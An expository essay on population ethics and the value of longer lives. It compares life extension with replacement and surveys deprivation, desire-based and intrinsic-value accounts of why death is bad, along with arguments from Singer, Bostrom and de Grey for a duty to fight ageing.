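# Is There a Duty to Prevent Involuntary Death? Population Ethics and the Value of Longer Lives

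## The question and the ideas it rests on

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Much of its literature is about births. Philosophers debate, for instance, whether a couple has a moral reason to have a happy child, or whether a huge population with mediocre lives could be better than a small one with excellent lives. Theories in population ethics also apply to how long people live. If medicine lets people live much longer, and the world can support only so many people at a time, fewer new people may be born.

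Does valuing life commit a person to preventing deaths that people do not want? And is it better to extend one person's life than to have another person live the same years? These questions are easy to confuse because "valuing life" can mean caring that each living person goes on living, or wanting the world to contain plenty of good life, whoever lives it. Both attitudes are reasons to save a drowning child, but they can conflict over saving a woman of 85 with a failing heart if her survival means that somebody else never exists.

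Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for medical treatments against ageing, argued in *Old People Are People Too* that everyone has a duty to fight ageing. It was the lead essay of an exchange in the online journal Cato Unbound, whose editors had framed the choice starkly, as a duty to "do everything possible to achieve radical life extension" or a duty to accept that life is finite. Philosophers tend to start with a more basic comparison, between life extension (lengthening the lives of people who exist, or will exist anyway) and replacement (letting people die at the usual age while new people come into existence in their place).

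### Unwanted deaths, and why preventing them means postponing them

An involuntary death is one that the person who dies does not want and has not chosen, whether it comes from ageing, disease, accident or violence. The term excludes suicide, assisted dying and self-sacrifice, which raise questions about autonomy that have their own literature. It also excludes the deaths of old people who have had enough of life and want to die, so these cases don't count against a duty to prevent involuntary death.

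The definition of involuntary death still includes peaceful deaths. Many people consider dying in one's sleep at a great age, without a long illness, a good death that doctors should perhaps not try to prevent. De Grey objects that someone who was getting a lot out of life until the night before might have disagreed if asked. The definition fits some other cases badly. A newborn has not chosen to die but has no view on the matter, and the same may be true of someone with very advanced dementia. The definition applies most clearly to people who would say they want to go on living.

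Nobody can prevent such a death for good. A surgeon who saves a patient of 40 changes when the patient dies and from what. Replying to de Grey, the political scientist Diana Schaub pointed out that this is true of even the most ambitious proposals, since people who never aged would still die in accidents, floods, wars and murders. If ageing stopped and everyone faced a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of dying each year, the average life would last about 1,000 years. Only about 37 per cent of people would reach their thousandth birthday, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 5,000.

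Nearer to present medicine, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, calculated what would happen if every ageing-related disease disappeared. Global life expectancy would rise by 17.4 years, to a little over 90. It would not rise further because old people would remain vulnerable to other things, such as respiratory and intestinal infections. (The calculation removes the diseases and leaves that vulnerability in place. A treatment that restored youthful resistance to infection would presumably do more.)

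The historical record also shows deaths being postponed. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) estimates that the average age at death worldwide rose from 46.8 years in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. Part of that rise reflects an older population rather than better survival at each age. The United Nations projects that more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17 per cent in 1995.

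A duty to prevent involuntary death, if there is one, is a duty to give people more time. How much the duty matters in a given case seems to depend on how much time the person would gain and how good that time would be. This fits the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for a person because, and to the extent that, it takes away good life she would have had.

### How many people die, and how many of them from ageing

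*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023, or about 165,000 a day. The estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that tracks death and illness in every country. United Nations projections, reported in StatisticsTimes' *world death and birth rate* (2025), give 63.1 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. The two figures cover different years and come from separate models. The UN projections also give about 363,000 births a day, so births currently outnumber deaths by about two to one.

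The share of deaths due to ageing is harder to estimate. Mortality statistics generally list diseases and injuries as causes of death, so the estimate depends on which diseases are considered ageing-related. In *What Is an Aging-Related Disease?*, Le Couteur and Thillainadesan (2022) found no standard definition and proposed counting a disease as ageing-related if the rate of new cases keeps rising throughout old age. Of the 92 non-communicable diseases they examined, 22 clearly met this definition, including dementia, stroke and ischaemic heart disease. Type 2 diabetes did not, because new cases become less common late in life. Ashwin and colleagues instead classified diseases by their burden at each age, and they counted type 2 diabetes as ageing-related.

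The nearest thing to a global figure comes from the 2023 review *Partial cellular reprogramming*, which attributes more than two-thirds of deaths each year to four groups of age-associated disease: cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes. That share of the 2023 total is roughly 110,000 deaths a day. The estimate is loose because it rests on older sources, includes people who die of cancer at 35, and leaves out dementia. De Grey puts the share at around 90 per cent in industrialised countries, but he is an advocate and the essay cites no source for the figure. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than "most deaths, and a larger majority in rich countries".

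Ashwin and colleagues give a lower figure for disease burden, attributing just over two-fifths of the global total to ageing-related diseases. Burden means years of healthy life lost to early death or disability. A baby who dies of malaria loses many more years than a man who dies of a stroke at 85, so childhood diseases weigh more heavily in a count of years than in a count of deaths. Anyone who cites these statistics in a moral argument has to decide which count matters, and that is partly a moral decision.

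### Better outcomes, duties and reasons

Philosophers distinguish axiological claims, which rank outcomes as better or worse, from deontic claims, which concern what someone has a duty to do. An axiological claim does not by itself establish a deontic one. It would be better if a stranger with failing kidneys received a healthy one, but it does not follow that you must give up one of yours, still less that a surgeon may take it from you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes how the two are usually connected: most people accept some obligation to make the world better, as long as they can do so without violating other moral constraints or sacrificing too much themselves.

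We can also have duties that do not depend on making the world better. Parents owe things to the children they already have, even if some other use of their time would do slightly more good. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2008) draws on this point, which he credits to Krister Bykvist. Nearly everyone would say that a couple should prolong their existing child's life rather than have another baby, but that answer may come from a belief about what parents owe their children. If so, it is poor evidence about which outcome is better.

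The two questions can therefore have different answers. A person could think that life extension and replacement are equally good and still insist that a doctor must treat the patient in front of her, or think that life extension is better and deny that anyone has to pay for it.

The idea of a pro tanto reason falls between "better" and "must". Such a reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. If you pass a car crash on the way and can help, the reason to help outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts for something, so you owe your friend an apology. Very few people would deny that there is a pro tanto reason to prevent an unwanted death. They disagree about how strong it is, what can defeat it, and whether there is a comparable reason to bring new people into existence.

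That last issue depends on the difference between what is good for a person and what is good in itself. Ten more healthy years are good for the woman who lives them, because without them she would have had less. According to *Population Ethics*, a survey chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, one can claim that the birth of a happy child makes the world better because it is good in itself, apart from any benefit to the parents or to society. Philosophers dispute whether it is also good for the child, because if she had never been born, nobody would have been deprived.

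### The pure case

Real choices about longevity also depend on facts about health, money and birth rates. Arrhenius sets those facts aside in what he calls the pure case.

It relies on the idea of lifetime welfare, which is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. The simplest way to measure it is to add up how well each year goes. But some goods may not belong to any particular year. Posthumous fame is the standard example, and a life's accomplishments may be another. Arrhenius assumes that the outcomes are equally good in these respects. He also leaves out any value that a long life might have simply for being long, because he wants the case to test that.

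Imagine, then, two ways the future might go. In one, five billion people live for 100 years each, and then another five billion people live for 100 years each. In the other, the original five billion live for 200 years and nobody follows them. Every year of every life is equally good. Counting each year as one unit of welfare gives these totals:

| | Replacement | Life extension |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 billion, then 5 billion more | 5 billion |
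| Length of each life | 100 years | 200 years |
| Total life-years | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Lifetime welfare per person | 100 | 200 |
| Total welfare | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Deaths | 10 billion | 5 billion |

The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that a person's 180th year is as good as her 30th and that each added century of life displaces exactly one century of somebody else's. Neither has to hold in practice.

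In the bottom row, everyone dies in both outcomes, and life extension involves half as many deaths only because half as many people ever live. If the aim were only to minimize deaths, the surest way would be for everyone to stop having children. A duty to prevent involuntary death must be a duty towards people who exist or will exist, and counting deaths does not capture it.

The main views in population ethics rank the two outcomes as follows.

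- On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total, whoever has it, so the two are equally good.
- On the average view, the better outcome is the one with more welfare per person, which is life extension, by 200 to 100.
- On critical-level views, adding a life makes the world better only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some positive threshold (the critical level), and life extension is better because the calculation subtracts that threshold five billion times instead of ten billion.
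- On person-affecting views, what matters wholly or mainly is how an outcome affects people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses, and life extension is better because the original five billion would otherwise lose half their lives.

The tie on the total view holds only if the totals are equal. As Arrhenius notes, under a theory of this kind, whether longer lives are the better policy in practice depends on whether they would raise or lower total welfare.

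The person-affecting ranking depends instead on the same five billion people existing in both outcomes. Suppose the choice concerned the distant future, and none of the people who would live to 200 were the same as those who would live to 100. Then neither outcome would be worse for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that a strict person-affecting view must then call the outcomes equally good or impossible to compare. Many people who hold such views also accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that there is a moral reason not to create miserable lives but none to create happy ones merely because they would be happy.

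## Why death is held to be bad

Death is bad for other people because families grieve, children lose parents, and work goes unfinished. Dying is often painful too. Philosophers usually set these harms aside and ask whether death, meaning the permanent end of a person's existence, is bad for the person who dies. That would be harder to explain, because the person no longer exists to suffer from it. Those who think it is bad for the person generally give one of three reasons: death takes away good life, it thwarts what the person wanted, or it destroys something that has value in itself.

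### Losing the life one would have had

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that we object to the loss of life and do not really mind the state of being dead. If doctors could freeze a man for 300 years and then wake him, his friends would be gone and his language might have changed, but he would have lost no conscious life. Nagel thought it would be inappropriate to pity him while he was frozen. Almost everyone would also be indifferent between dying now and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking up.

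Later philosophers, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley among them, developed this idea into the deprivation account. As Bergström (2014) sets out Feldman's version, the value of a possible course of events for a person is everything in it that is good for her minus everything in it that is bad for her. The badness of a death is then a subtraction:

badness of her death = value of the life she would have had − value of the life she has

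Suppose three women die at 20, 50 and 90, and every year of life is worth one unit.

| Age at death | Age she would have reached | Value of the life she would have had | Value of the life she has | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 82 | 20 | 62 |
| 50 | 84 | 84 | 50 | 34 |
| 90 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 4 |

The years already lived appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. The oldest woman's loss is small because she had little time left, not because she had already lived 70 years longer than the youngest. Someone who says she has had her fair share is appealing to a different idea, fairness between people.

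Death can also be good for the person who dies, if the rest of their life would have been bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five years of suffering, but good for her if she would have had 25 wretched years followed by five tolerable ones.

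How much a death deprives someone of depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is not always clear. Ekendahl (2012) discusses cases in which something else was about to kill the same person, using Charles XII of Sweden as the example. If a second bullet would have killed the king a moment later, the first deprived him of almost nothing, yet his death still seems a serious loss.

Such cases are common in old age. A woman of 90 who dies of a heart attack might otherwise have died of pneumonia the following winter. She has lost a few months compared with surviving the heart attack, but far more compared with never having aged. At a constant risk of death of one in a thousand per year, all three women in the table could have expected to live about another 1,000 years, and if those years were equally good, their deaths would be equally bad.

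Nagel thought the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil was that missing out on something may be a misfortune only if it was a realistic possibility. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and most people think only the first death was tragic. A mole is not unlucky to be nearly blind, and few people think that lacking genius harms them, though their lives might have gone better with it. Nagel replied that a thing can be both inevitable and bad. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less awful. Death at 80, he suggested, may just be "a more widespread tragedy". This is a good reply to the claim that death is harmless because it is normal, but it does not settle how remote an alternative can be before missing it stops counting as a loss. For example, a patient who cannot afford an existing treatment has lost something more definite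 than a patient who dies before anyone invents one.

### Wanting to go on living

Bernard Williams explained the badness of death through what people want. A woman who wants to die may still want to be warm and well fed for as long as she is alive. That desire is conditional on her being alive, so it gives her no reason to live. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life wants it whether or not he is there to see it. Williams called desires like the father's categorical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they give a person a reason to stay alive, because by surviving he can help to bring about what he wants. A death that thwarts them is a misfortune. (Williams also thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of them.)

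Williams's account can reverse the order in the table. If the woman of 50 has lost interest in everything and the woman of 90 is desperate to finish a history of her village, the older woman's death may be worse. The account also explains why it matters that a death is involuntary, since it holds that death is bad because it defeats the wish to live and the projects behind that wish. The deprivation account treats the wish mainly as a sign that the life ahead is good.

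Thwarted desires probably cannot fully explain why death is bad. Jeff McMahan examined this explanation in *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (1992). A newborn has no projects for death to thwart. A ten-year-old boy who would have fallen in love with physics at 16 does not yet want to do physics, but missing it seems to be part of what is bad about his death.

If death were bad only because it thwarts desires, people could also protect themselves by giving up every desire it might thwart. The philosopher Steven Luper answers that this would backfire, because death would still stop them from forming and fulfilling new desires, and in the meantime they would have given up much of what makes life good. His answer seems right, but it relies on the deprivation account because it appeals to the good things people would miss.

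### Value in life itself

Nagel also thought it is good to be alive, whatever a particular life contains. He wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". Suppose being able to perceive, think and want things is worth three units a year, and the events of a bad year total minus two. The year is still worth one unit, so a death that removes it is bad.

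The Stanford entry takes Nagel to mean that no amount of misery could make continued life bad for someone. It objects that people sensibly prefer unconsciousness to feeling a surgeon's knife. But Nagel allows in his essay that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh the value of being alive. On that reading, he thought a life can stop being worth living, but only if it gets very bad.

Nagel described a value for the person who is alive. In *Life's Dominion*, a book about abortion and euthanasia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) described a value that does not depend on anyone's interests. He argued that most people regard human life as sacred in roughly the way they regard great art, and think that destroying it is a shame in itself. But they do not regard life as "incrementally good", which would mean that the more human lives there are, the better.

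Dworkin held that people deplore death when it wastes what has been invested in a life. Nature or God invests by producing a new human being. Parents and the surrounding culture then invest in her, and she increasingly does so herself through her plans and attachments. Death wastes these investments when it comes before they have been realised. An infant's death wastes little human investment and an adolescent's wastes a great deal, while a very old person has usually realised most of what she was likely to. Dworkin thought that the tragedy people see in a death increases with age from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, stays level until at least early middle age, and then decreases.

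Nobody has invested anything in a person who never exists, so someone can believe that any life, once begun, is bad to cut short and also that there is no reason to create more lives. Dworkin's view therefore appeals to people who favour life extension over replacement. It gives less support to radical life extension, because he measured waste against a natural course of life that ends after a normal span. If a man dies at 95 with his plans fulfilled, little has been wasted. An advocate of longer lives would have to add that people with more time would make new investments, and that these would deserve the same protection.

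Critics have questioned Dworkin's comparison with art. In *The Sanctity of Human Life*, a review of Dworkin's book, Eric Rakowski argued that most people with non-religious doubts about abortion think we owe a fetus some of the respect due to the reasoning person it could become. If so, their concern is for that individual, and the impersonal value of life explains less than Dworkin supposed. The contrast between sacred and incremental value is also less clear than it looks, since someone who would be appalled to see a Vermeer burn might well wish that Vermeer had painted more.

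### Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) denied that death is bad for the person who dies. Following the Stanford entry's reconstruction, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have good or bad experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes her none, since she no longer exists.
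4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

The argument does not apply to painful dying, which Epicurus could agree is bad.

Nagel rejected the first premise. Suppose your closest friends betray you and you never find out. Most people think something bad has happened to you. An Epicurean can reply that you might have found out, whereas the dead cannot find out anything. Taylor Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, describes John Martin Fischer's answer. Fischer adds a man called White who makes sure you cannot find out, and the betrayal still seems bad for you.

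Martha Nussbaum pointed out that in such cases the victim at least exists. Defenders of the deprivation account have responded with cases in which the victim no longer exists. Virgil reportedly asked for the *Aeneid* to be burned at his death. If someone had burned it, his life's work would have come to almost nothing, and Nussbaum herself later found it plausible that this would have changed the significance of his life. A committed Epicurean will say that the burning would have made no difference to Virgil. Cyr concludes that neither side seems able to persuade the other with examples.

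The second premise is easier to attack. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain, even if it gives her no pleasure. If something can be good for her by preventing bad experiences, it can also be bad for her by preventing good ones. The deprivation account is only the view that death can be bad for her in this way.

There is still a puzzle about when death harms the person who dies. While she is alive she has not yet died, and afterwards there is nobody to harm. Philosophers have proposed several answers.

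- The harm comes before death. George Pitcher suggested that if your death is going to thwart a desire you have now, you may be worse off now.
- The harm comes after death, during the time when the person would have been enjoying life. Bradley defends this answer. Critics object that a dead person has no level of welfare at all, not even zero, so she cannot be worse off then.
- The harm has no particular time. Feldman argued that "her death is bad for her" compares the values of two whole lives, and that such a comparison is true timelessly, as it is true that six is less than seven. Nagel also thought that we can say who suffers the loss without being able to say exactly when.

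Feldman's answer fits the subtraction best, since the formula does not include a time at which the loss occurs. It will not satisfy someone who insists that a harm must make a person worse off at some moment, and that disagreement continues.

Whether death is bad for the person who dies may matter less in practice than it first appears. *Good to die*, a paper that works within an Epicurean framework, concludes that death is almost always good for the person who dies, yet often less good than not dying. For someone deciding whether to save a life, the comparison between dying and not dying is what matters.

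### Lucretius and the time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, asked his readers to look back at the eternity before they were born. It was nothing to them, and he thought the time after death would be no different. Cyr puts the argument as follows:

1. Not existing before birth is not bad for a person.
2. There is no relevant difference between not existing before birth and not existing after death.
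3. So not existing after death is not bad for her.

Feldman rejects the first premise. If an early death deprives someone of good years, so does a late birth, and we should try to regard both as bad. This is consistent, but few people can bring themselves to regret the centuries they missed. This may be partly because someone who imagines being born 40 years earlier usually imagines dying 40 years earlier too, which would give her no extra life.

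Nagel rejected the second premise. He argued that a person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born a century earlier would have been somebody else. Frozen embryos seem to be counterexamples, since a clinic that thaws an embryo after 30 years could have thawed it after one. Nagel admitted in a footnote that he was not satisfied with his argument.

Frederik Kaufman tried to repair it by distinguishing the human being from the person she cares about being. He agreed that the same human being could perhaps have started life earlier, but argued that she would then have had different memories, attachments and character, and so would not have been the person she now cares about being. A later death adds to the life of the person she already is. Cyr objects that people do regret past deprivations that made them who they are. A woman can reasonably wish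 she had received a decent education as a child, even though it would have changed her a great deal.

Anthony Brueckner and Fischer relied instead on our attitudes to time. In their example, you wake up in a hospital that is testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The nurse is not sure whether you had the drug yesterday or will have it tomorrow. You would hope to have it tomorrow. Death deprives us of future pleasures, which we care about, while late birth deprives us only of past ones, which we don't. Feldman argued that their principle does not solve the problem on any interpretation. An Epicurean can also ask whether this preference for future pleasure is rational. Brueckner and Fischer now say that it is, though someone who agrees with Lucretius may not accept that without further argument.

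The Stanford entry offers a more practical explanation. People have plans, and only more time in the future would let them carry those plans out. It is also too late to change when someone was born. Even if Feldman is right that being born late is a loss, that gives no reason to care less about a death that somebody could prevent.

### The newborn, the young adult and the very old

The deprivation formula implies that the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence, when the most life lies ahead. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, Jeff McMahan finds this very hard to believe. He thinks the death of a teenager is clearly a greater misfortune than the death of a fetus at 28 weeks. He criticises the Global Burden of Disease study for measuring loss by the plain formula and counting lives from birth. Together, he says, these choices imply that saving a certain number of very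 premature babies takes priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

His alternative, the time-relative interest account, draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagined a surgeon transplanting the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies. The two people who wake up cannot both be him, since they are different people, yet he seems to have kept most of what matters in survival. Parfit concluded that a person's reason for special concern about her own future comes from the psychological ties between her present and future selves, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, rather than from identity as such. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these ties can be weak or strong.

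McMahan concludes that how bad death is for a person depends mainly on how much good life she loses and how strongly she is connected, when she dies, to the person who would have lived it. He gives no numbers, but multiplying a made-up figure for each factor illustrates the account.

| | Good years lost | Average strength of ties to those years | Time-relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 82 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
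| Woman of 20 | 62 | 0.6 | 37.2 |
| Woman of 90 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The young adult's death counts as by far the worst on any plausible figures, but the order of the other two depends on the figures chosen. Doubling the newborn's ties would double her loss, and severe dementia could reduce the old woman's ties to almost nothing.

John Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, also wants to explain why an infant's death seems less bad, but he finds problems with this way of explaining it. One problem arises from comparing three lives. Life A has three periods worth 1, −1 and 4, life B has three periods worth 1 each, and life C ends after a single period worth 1. A is better overall than B, and B is better than C. But at the end of the first period of A, a person may have such weak ties to the third period that her interests favour dying over going through the bad second period. C then seems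 better than A, which makes the ranking circular.

McMahan replies that there is no circularity, because what is in someone's interests at a particular moment differs from how good her life is as a whole. The reply works, but it limits the account to describing how strong a person's stake in surviving is. McMahan says explicitly that the account does not measure how much worse a death makes the outcome, so someone who accepts it still needs another theory to decide whether life extension is a better outcome than replacement.

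It is also not obvious why injuring a fetus is seriously wrong if the fetus has almost no stake in its own future. McMahan used to answer that the injury would frustrate the strong interests of the person it grows into. In *Utilitarianism and Interests*, he explains why he now thinks this answer often fails. A woman born with spina bifida may have a partner, children and a career that she would never have had without it, and may have no reason to wish for the other life. He now thinks that inflicting such an injury is, in many cases, much like creating a less well-off person instead of a better-off one. He likewise compares death at the very start of life to never having existed. At that stage, there is almost no difference between saving someone and creating someone.

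### When preventing a death is good

On the deprivation account, preventing a death is good for a person only if the life she gains is good on balance. The same is true on McMahan's account, which also gives her future less weight if her ties to it are weak. If Nagel is right about the value of experience, more futures are good on balance, but some still are not.

On the desire account, the value of survival to a person depends on whether it would help fulfil her categorical desires. For example, a man who faces two months of severe pain may want to live through them to meet his first grandchild. An earlier death might be better for him if only pleasure and pain count, but keeping him alive may well be good for him if his desires count. Many versions of the deprivation account can support the same conclusion, because they include fulfilled desires among the good things in a life.

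Preventing death is good in itself only if life has a value that does not depend on how it goes. Even people who believe in such a value rarely treat it as decisive. Dworkin regarded every premature death as a waste, but he thought disability, poverty and failure can also frustrate a life. He left open whether death is always the more serious frustration. In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães make the intrinsic value of life the first premise of their argument for research on ageing. But they allow that losing life can be neutral or even beneficial when suffering is so great that further life would bring "no redeeming goods".

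None of these reasons for thinking that death is bad gives us, by itself, a reason to create anyone. Nagel observed that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him or for the world, but it was not a misfortune for the children he never had.

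## The case for a duty to prevent involuntary death

Showing that death is bad for the person who dies does not yet show that anyone else must prevent it. Advocates of longer lives fill the gap with a principle about preventing harm. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Continued life is good for people who want it, as long as it would be worth living.
2. Losing it is a serious harm to them.
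3. We have a duty to prevent serious harm when we can do so at reasonable cost.
4. Death from ageing is a harm of this kind, and we can prevent or delay it at reasonable cost.
5. So we have a duty to prevent or delay death from ageing.

"Harm" here means a serious loss, whether or not anybody caused it. Few people would reject the same argument applied to drowning or malaria. People mostly dispute premise 4 and how much premise 3 requires.

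### From the drowning child to the drowning grandmother

The best-known version of premise 3 comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 article about famine. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy your clothes, but you clearly ought to do it. He explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. Luczak (2025) points out in *Rethinking Singer* that the article also contains a weaker principle, which requires us to act only when we would give up nothing morally significant. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries must also help strangers starving far away.

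The political theorist Colin Farrelly (2012), in *The Duty to Extend the “Biological Warranty Period” (Part 1)*, changes the pond example so that the person drowning is a grandmother. She slips while playing with her grandson, hits her head on a rock and lies unconscious in the water, and the boy is too weak to lift her. A passer-by must obviously pull her out, whatever her age. Farrelly concludes that the duty to aid covers people at every stage of life. His "biological warranty period" is the biological limit on human life expectancy, which he puts at about 85 years unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

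In *The Duty to Extend the “Biological Warranty Period” (Part 2)*, Farrelly rewrote the opening of Singer's article, which described refugees dying in East Bengal in 1971. The new version describes people dying of cancer, heart disease, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, while hardly anyone gives money to research on ageing, writes to a politician about it or demonstrates in the street.

The grandmother's case shows that old people's lives matter. But rescuing her only gives her the years she would have had anyway, whereas slowing her ageing would give her years that nobody has had before. A critic could say that these extra years are a benefit, and that Singer's principle only requires us to prevent bad things. Farrelly replies that we can describe most aid either way, since giving someone food benefits them and also prevents starvation. The deprivation account, on which losing good years is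 a harm, supports him.

This reply could wrongly imply that missing out on any benefit, such as genius, is a harm. Farrelly largely avoids the problem by emphasising disease, pain and disability, which nearly everyone agrees are bad. But a duty to prevent disease is different from a duty to prevent death. Providing a drug that kept everyone perfectly healthy until they died in their sleep at 85 would fulfil the first duty but leave a great many involuntary deaths.

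De Grey thinks no such drug is likely, because most people do not die until they have an advanced age-related disease. Anyone who wants to end the suffering of old age must therefore accept much longer lives as a side effect, and should ask whether that side effect is bad enough to outweigh the benefit. In *Immortal ethics*, the bioethicist John Harris similarly warns against rejecting cures for terrible diseases because they would also lengthen life. If they are right about the biology, a duty to prevent the diseases of old age would lead to longer lives even if nobody thought longer lives were valuable.

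### Bostrom's dragon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case with a story, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002). A dragon demands 10,000 people every evening, and eventually 100,000. The victims are always old, though in this world old people are as healthy as the young. The king employs officials to collect the victims and builds a railway to carry them to the dragon's mountain. Over the centuries people come to regard the dragon as a fact of life, and learned men explain that being eaten is part of what it means to be human.

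Then some scientists find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and they ask for money to build a missile. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality elegantly praises the finitude of life. A small boy says the dragon is bad and he wants his granny back. The king pays for the missile. Twelve years later it kills the dragon, and the king is horrified to think how many people would have lived if the work had started sooner.

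Bostrom argues that the people in the story have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon. He calls our situation "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning that it has the same moral structure, and concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. Like Farrelly, he argues for longer healthy lives, and he thinks extra years of sickness would be pointless. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, so if a cure arrived a year late, more people would die in that year than live in Canada.

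The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks ageing must be acceptable because people accept it. But it differs from real ageing in ways that make the duty look stronger. The king's officials take people to the dragon, so the state is helping to kill them, whereas no government makes people age. The victims are also healthy, so the years they gain will be good ones. And the king knows the new material works before he pays for the missile.

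Bostrom admits that research on ageing had not yet reached that stage. In the 2026 interview *João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity*, the biologist says that the field still has no treatments that demonstrably work. He says the most robust intervention is still cutting calories, which researchers first demonstrated in 1935.

The fable also contains an argument for caution. The missile is ready a week early, and launching it at once would save 700,000 people. But a miss would delay the project by about four years, and at 100,000 deaths a day, about 146 million people would die in that time. So launching early is worthwhile only if another week of checks would reduce the risk of failure by less than about half a percentage point. The king decides to wait. At the end he regrets having started so late, which is not a reason to rush an untested treatment into use.

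### Killing, letting die and the booby-trap bomb

De Grey makes a stronger claim than Farrelly or Bostrom. He writes that "action and inaction are morally indistinguishable", so a society that could defeat ageing sooner but does not try is causing deaths. He also denies that extending a life differs from saving one. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan objected that longer life expectancy "does not save lives; it only forestalls death". De Grey answered that the same is true of curing a sick baby, who will also die eventually. For de Grey, saving someone means giving them a chance to live longer than they otherwise could, and he accepts that this makes a death at 2,000 as tragic as a death at two.

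De Grey's main argument is that if delay does not matter when we kill people, it does not matter when we save them. Courts punish a murderer who plants a booby-trap bomb as severely as one who uses a gun, although the bomb may kill its victim much later. The example is convincing about delay. But both murderers act, so it cannot show that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, which de Grey asserts without argument.

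By contrast, the common law of England and the United States distinguishes inflicting harm from failing to prevent it, and imposes no duty to rescue anyone with whom you have no special relationship, according to *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980). But the law can be wrong about morality, and many people find this rule shocking.

Philosophers have tested the distinction between killing and letting die with pairs of cases. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but when he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that the distinction does not matter in itself. Philippa Foot described a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. It seems permissible for her to drive past one person who also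 needs rescuing, but not to run over someone who is trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

Foot's example suggests that the distinction matters, at least sometimes. Jones may seem as bad as Smith because he wanted the boy dead and could have saved him without giving anything up. Most people who spend their money on something other than ageing research are much more like the driver who goes past.

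Han and de Magalhães say that treating inaction as morally neutral is a well-documented psychological bias that becomes harder to defend as the harm becomes more predictable and preventable. Experiments can show that people judge omissions more leniently, but whether they are wrong to do so is a moral question. In the interview, de Magalhães says that nobody sensible would kill people to solve overpopulation, and asks why we would let them die of disease for the same reason. Someone who accepts Foot's distinction could reply that killing is worse. His conclusion still seems right, because withholding a treatment to keep the population down would mean wanting the patients to die, as Jones wanted his cousin to.

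Advocates do not need de Grey's claim that actions and omissions are equivalent, because a person can think killing is far worse than letting die and still condemn the passer-by who leaves the grandmother in the pond. Without that claim, though, advocates cannot say the duty to save is as strict as the duty not to kill. Any duty to save people has to involve choosing between them, because we cannot save everyone at once, whereas we can avoid killing anyone.

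### Respecting life and producing more of it

Someone might agree that life is valuable but doubt that we should try to produce as much of it as possible. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. A politician who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as she can, and might tell a lie if it would make ten other people more truthful, whereas a politician who honours honesty doesn't lie.

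T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who betrayed one friend to gain two would not understand what friendship is. He thought that valuing human life is also mainly a matter of respect, which involves seeing reasons not to destroy lives, to protect them and to want them to go well. Like Dworkin's view, Scanlon's does not commit anyone to creating more people.

Respect for life rules out some ways of extending it. Suppose scientists could develop a treatment a year sooner by performing fatal experiments on a hundred unwilling patients. If ageing causes about 110,000 deaths a day, the experiments would postpone some 40 million deaths. Someone who only wanted to promote life would have to approve of them. Anyone who respected life would refuse, as would most advocates of longer lives. Han and de Magalhães object to using living people as instruments of population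 policy, and the same objection applies to research.

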